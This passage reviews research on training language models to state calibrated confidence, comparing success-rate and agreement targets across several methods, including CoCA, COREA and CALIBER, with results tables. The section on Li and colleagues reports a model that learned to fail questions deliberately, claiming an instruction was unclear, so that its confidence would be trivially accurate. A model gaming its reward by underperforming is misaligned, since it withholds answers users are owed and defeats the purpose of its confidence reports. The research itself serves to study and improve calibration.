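A small number of reference answers can correct much of that difference. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, train in two stages. The first stage uses agreement, the share of 20 samples that match the model's greedy answer, on more than 560,000 factual questions. The second uses success rates on only 1,000 questions. An extra output gives the confidence based on the question, before the model answers, and the training leaves the model's answers unchanged.

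The table gives AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average covers five datasets, one of which is 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles.

| Training labels | Average | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.712 | 0.544 |
| 1,000 success rates only | 0.734 | 0.762 |
| Agreement, then 1,000 success rates | 0.844 | 0.821 |
| More than 560,000 success rates | 0.862 | 0.840 |

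On 2WikiMultihopQA, training on agreement produced confidence scores barely better than guessing. The cause was the training target, since agreement measured directly from 20 samples had an AUROC of only 0.554. The model answered 31.5% of the questions correctly, and the measured agreement had an ECE of 0.28. After the second stage, the trained confidence had an ECE of 0.05.

The first stage doesn't always help. Compared with using 1,000 success rates alone, it raised Llama3-8B-Instruct's average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.795 but lowered its AUROC on 2WikiMultihopQA from 0.771 to 0.748. The models gave short factual answers without reasoning, so these results may not apply to long reasoning traces.

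### Writing the success rate as text

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B, a small instruction-tuned model, to write its confidence after a short answer. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the paper's title, the targets measured success rate, not agreement among the answers.

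Cacioli's preregistered plan was to train the model only on questions where its most common answer was right. This was meant to avoid teaching the model wrong answers, but it also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. After training, the model still stated high confidence for almost every question, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. Under the plan's rules, this result meant the project should stop.

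Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, which was not in the plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached 0.501, so the gain depended on matching the right target to each question.

The rescued model almost always stated one of two confidence values. On 1,000 test questions, it stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. This implies an ECE of about 0.18. The training targets were nearly as extreme, since the model had got all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 84.6% of the questions.

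Accuracy on TriviaQA also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. It fell to 49.6% in the preregistered version, so training on wrong answers was not the main cause. In both versions, the training examples included an answer as well as a confidence, which could have changed how the model answered.

The trained model's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.774, while a linear probe on the original model's activations reached 0.837, so the stated confidence still left out information that the activations contained. Cacioli compares the 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten samples and attributes the difference to compressing them into one response. That comparison is misleading because the ten-sample score counts right answers, which requires the answer key.

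In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to chain-of-thought reasoning. They sampled ten traces for each GSM8K training question and used the share that reached the right answer as the target for the confidence stated after the answer. The training loss covered only the stated confidence, not the trace or the answer. The table shows results before and after training for two small instruction-tuned models.

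| Model | Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | GSM8K | 68.7 → 71.3 | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.506 → 0.813 |
| | MATH-500 | 41.2 → 56.6 | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.496 → 0.630 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GSM8K | 67.9 → 69.6 | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.496 → 0.677 |
| | MATH-500 | 55.0 → 56.4 | 0.379 → 0.259 | 0.599 → 0.603 |

Accuracy rose in all four cases, unlike in Cacioli's experiment. The Llama model also wrote longer traces and checked its work more often, although no training example showed it how.

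Part of the drop in ECE came from the model stating lower confidence. When Jang and colleagues trained the Llama model on random confidence labels, its ECE on GSM8K still fell to about 0.11, roughly half the original error and only 0.05 higher than with the correct labels. The random labels can't have taught the model which questions it would get right.

The training target can come from a probe instead of a success rate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* takes a reasoning model's responses to factual questions, replaces the stated confidence with the score of a calibrated probe, and trains the model on the edited responses. Users then need only the model's text, not its activations.

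### Confidence before or after the answer

Jang and colleagues also tried asking the model for its confidence before the reasoning trace. Accuracy fell below the untrained model's, and the drop was sharp without a penalty to keep the trace and answer close to the original model's. A confidence number written first becomes part of the context for the reasoning, so training the model to produce it can disturb that reasoning.

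*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCA, which is designed to avoid this problem. The model writes a confidence $s$ and then solves the problem. During reinforcement learning, it does this several times per question, and the target for $s$ is $\hat p(x)$, the share of those attempts that reach the right answer. The reward for the confidence is $-(s-\hat p(x))^2$, and the rest of the response gets the usual correctness reward. As in DCPO, each reward affects only its own tokens.

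When Li and colleagues trained a model first for accuracy and then only for calibration, it learned to fail questions by not answering them, because a model that never answers can predict its success rate perfectly. For example, when asked to evaluate an expression given that $\tan\alpha=2$, it output a confidence of 0.005 and a statement that the instruction was unclear.

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with both rewards lowered the ECE of its stated confidence from 0.52 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.58 to 0.26 on factual questions. The model states its confidence in about ten tokens before it reasons, so a system can send a question to another model without first generating a reasoning trace. A separate probe ranked the mathematics questions better than CoCA did, with an AUROC of 0.84 compared with 0.71, but its ECE rose to 0.71 on code, where CoCA's was 0.16.

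*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes COREA, a system that uses the group's success rate as the target for confidence stated after reasoning. A small model answers if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the question to a larger one. On mathematics datasets it hadn't trained on, the system cost 21.5% less than the large model alone and was 1.7 percentage points less accurate.

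Zhang and colleagues also compared two training targets, the group's success rate and each response's own correctness. Training on the group's success rate gave a lower ECE with an absolute-distance penalty (0.12 against 0.16) but a higher ECE with a squared penalty (0.31 against 0.17). They suspect that unstable training caused the higher ECE.

### CALIBER: a different target for each estimate

Finlay and colleagues argue that the target for a model's confidence should depend on when the model states it. Their method, CALIBER, asks the model for its confidence before it reasons and again after it answers. The first target is the success rate across a group of responses to the same question, and the second is whether that particular answer is correct. If 24 of 32 responses are right, the target before reasoning is 0.75 for all of them. The target after answering is 1 for the 24 right responses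 and 0 for the other eight.

The choice between group and single-response targets matters less for the confidence stated before reasoning than this argument implies. As in Yang and colleagues' theorem, scoring that confidence against single responses adds only the variance of correctness, so the best number to state is the expected accuracy under either target. The group target mainly reduces noise. The choice matters more after reasoning, because a group target of 0.75 barely trains the model to lower its confidence when a particular trace goes wrong.

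In one example, CALIBER's 7-billion-parameter model stated a confidence of 0.8 before answering a physics question. Its working gave an answer of zero, which was not among the four options, so it attributed the mismatch to a typo and chose one of the options. It then lowered its confidence to 0.3, and the answer it chose was wrong.

### Five methods under one protocol

Finlay and colleagues compared CALIBER with four other calibration methods and ordinary RLVR. They used each method to train two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on the same 30,000 mathematics problems with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. In the versions marked "lite", the model states its confidence at the same point as in the original method, and the confidence has the same target, but other features, such as separate rewards for different tokens, are left out. RLCR, which rewards correctness minus squared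 confidence error, needed no such change.

The table gives results on 1,000 other problems from the same source.

| Method | Confidence and its target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | No target | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 |
| RLCR | After, own correctness | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | After, group success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 |
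| CoCA-lite | Before, group success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 |
| DCPO-lite | After, average of both targets | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 |
| CALIBER | Before and after, matched targets | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 |

CALIBER was clearly best on the smaller model. On the larger one, its ECE was nearly the same as those of CoCA-lite, DCPO-lite and RLCR. Finlay and colleagues also used these 1,000 problems to choose which stage of each training run to report, so differences this small mean little. CALIBER's accuracy was 0.9 percentage points below RLVR's on the smaller model and 1.6 points below on the larger.

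CoCA-lite had a low ECE of 0.023 on the larger model, but its AUROC of 0.508 was close to chance. Its Brier score was 0.143, about what it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence equal to its 82.8% accuracy. The model had learned roughly how often it was right overall, but not which of its answers were more likely to be right.

The group target makes this kind of collapse likely. All responses to a question share one target, so their confidence rewards differ only if their stated numbers differ. If every response states 0.8, the confidence reward doesn't indicate how to improve, while the correctness reward still varies. The original CoCA scales the two rewards separately, which may explain why its AUROC on mathematics was between 0.71 and 0.88. CALIBER instead begins with a warm-up that trains only the confidence before reasoning. The warm-up took 400 of the 500 training steps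 for the smaller model and 100 for the larger.

On unfamiliar questions, CALIBER had the lowest ECE on GPQA and TriviaQA for both models, and on SimpleQA for the smaller one. COREA-lite often ranked answers better. For example, its AUROC on TriviaQA for the smaller model was 0.840, compared with 0.809 for CALIBER. A group target can produce a good AUROC because much of the score depends on separating easy questions from hard ones.

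### What happened to the estimate before reasoning

CALIBER's scores in that comparison measure the confidence it states after reasoning, so they don't directly test the earlier estimate. But Finlay and colleagues report average confidence separately for right and wrong responses, and weighting those averages by accuracy gives the figures below.

| Model | Dataset | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Accuracy |
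|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Mathematics | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| | GPQA | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| | SimpleQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 30B | Mathematics | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| | GPQA | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| | SimpleQA | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The smaller model's first estimate changed with the difficulty of the dataset, though not enough on SimpleQA, while the larger model's barely changed. On SimpleQA, the larger model's first estimate averaged about 88%, but only 5% of its answers were correct, so the ECE of that estimate must have been at least 0.83. CALIBER therefore trained the larger model to judge its finished answers much better than it trained it to predict its success in advance.

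Finlay and colleagues suggest that CALIBER works well on new tasks because estimating the chance of success first helps the model judge its answer later. The larger model's results are evidence against this, because its first estimate was almost constant but its later one was still well calibrated on GPQA.

### Swapping the targets

Finlay and colleagues tested whether it matters which target each confidence is matched to by training a version with the two targets swapped. They scored confidence before reasoning against the single response, and confidence after reasoning against the group's success rate. The table compares the ECE of confidence after reasoning.

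| Dataset | Swapped, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | Swapped, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.143 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.256 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.529 | 0.296 | 0.536 | 0.399 |

Matched targets gave a lower ECE in seven of the eight comparisons, including all six on unfamiliar tasks. The effect on ranking was smaller and less consistent. CALIBER had a higher AUROC in six of the eight, but not on GPQA for the smaller model or SimpleQA for the larger one.

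The two versions also followed different training schedules. The swapped version trained for 400 steps on COREA-lite's rewards, which include correctness, and then for only 100 on the full set of rewards. For the larger model, CALIBER trained for 100 warm-up steps and then for 400 on the full set. Some of CALIBER's advantage on the larger model may therefore come from the schedule.

### Keeping the target up to date

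A success rate describes the model that produced the samples, and further training can make that rate inaccurate. In Li and colleagues' experiments, RLVR raised the mathematics accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 13.8% to 39.4%. After that training, confidence targets measured beforehand would have been about 26 percentage points too low on average.

CoCA, COREA and CALIBER avoid this by computing the target from the responses they already sample for reinforcement learning. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) does the same for on-policy distillation. It periodically copies the latest weights into the sampling software, draws new responses and recalculates the success rates.

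Li and colleagues also argue that fixed targets encourage a predictor to rely on superficial signs of difficulty. Their comparison of CoCA with a probe doesn't isolate this effect, because CoCA trains the whole model while the probe only reads the model's activations.

Fixed targets are less of a problem when confidence training leaves the answers unchanged, as in the methods of Zollo et al. and Ni et al. Even then, the targets go out of date when the developer updates the model or changes the sampling temperature.
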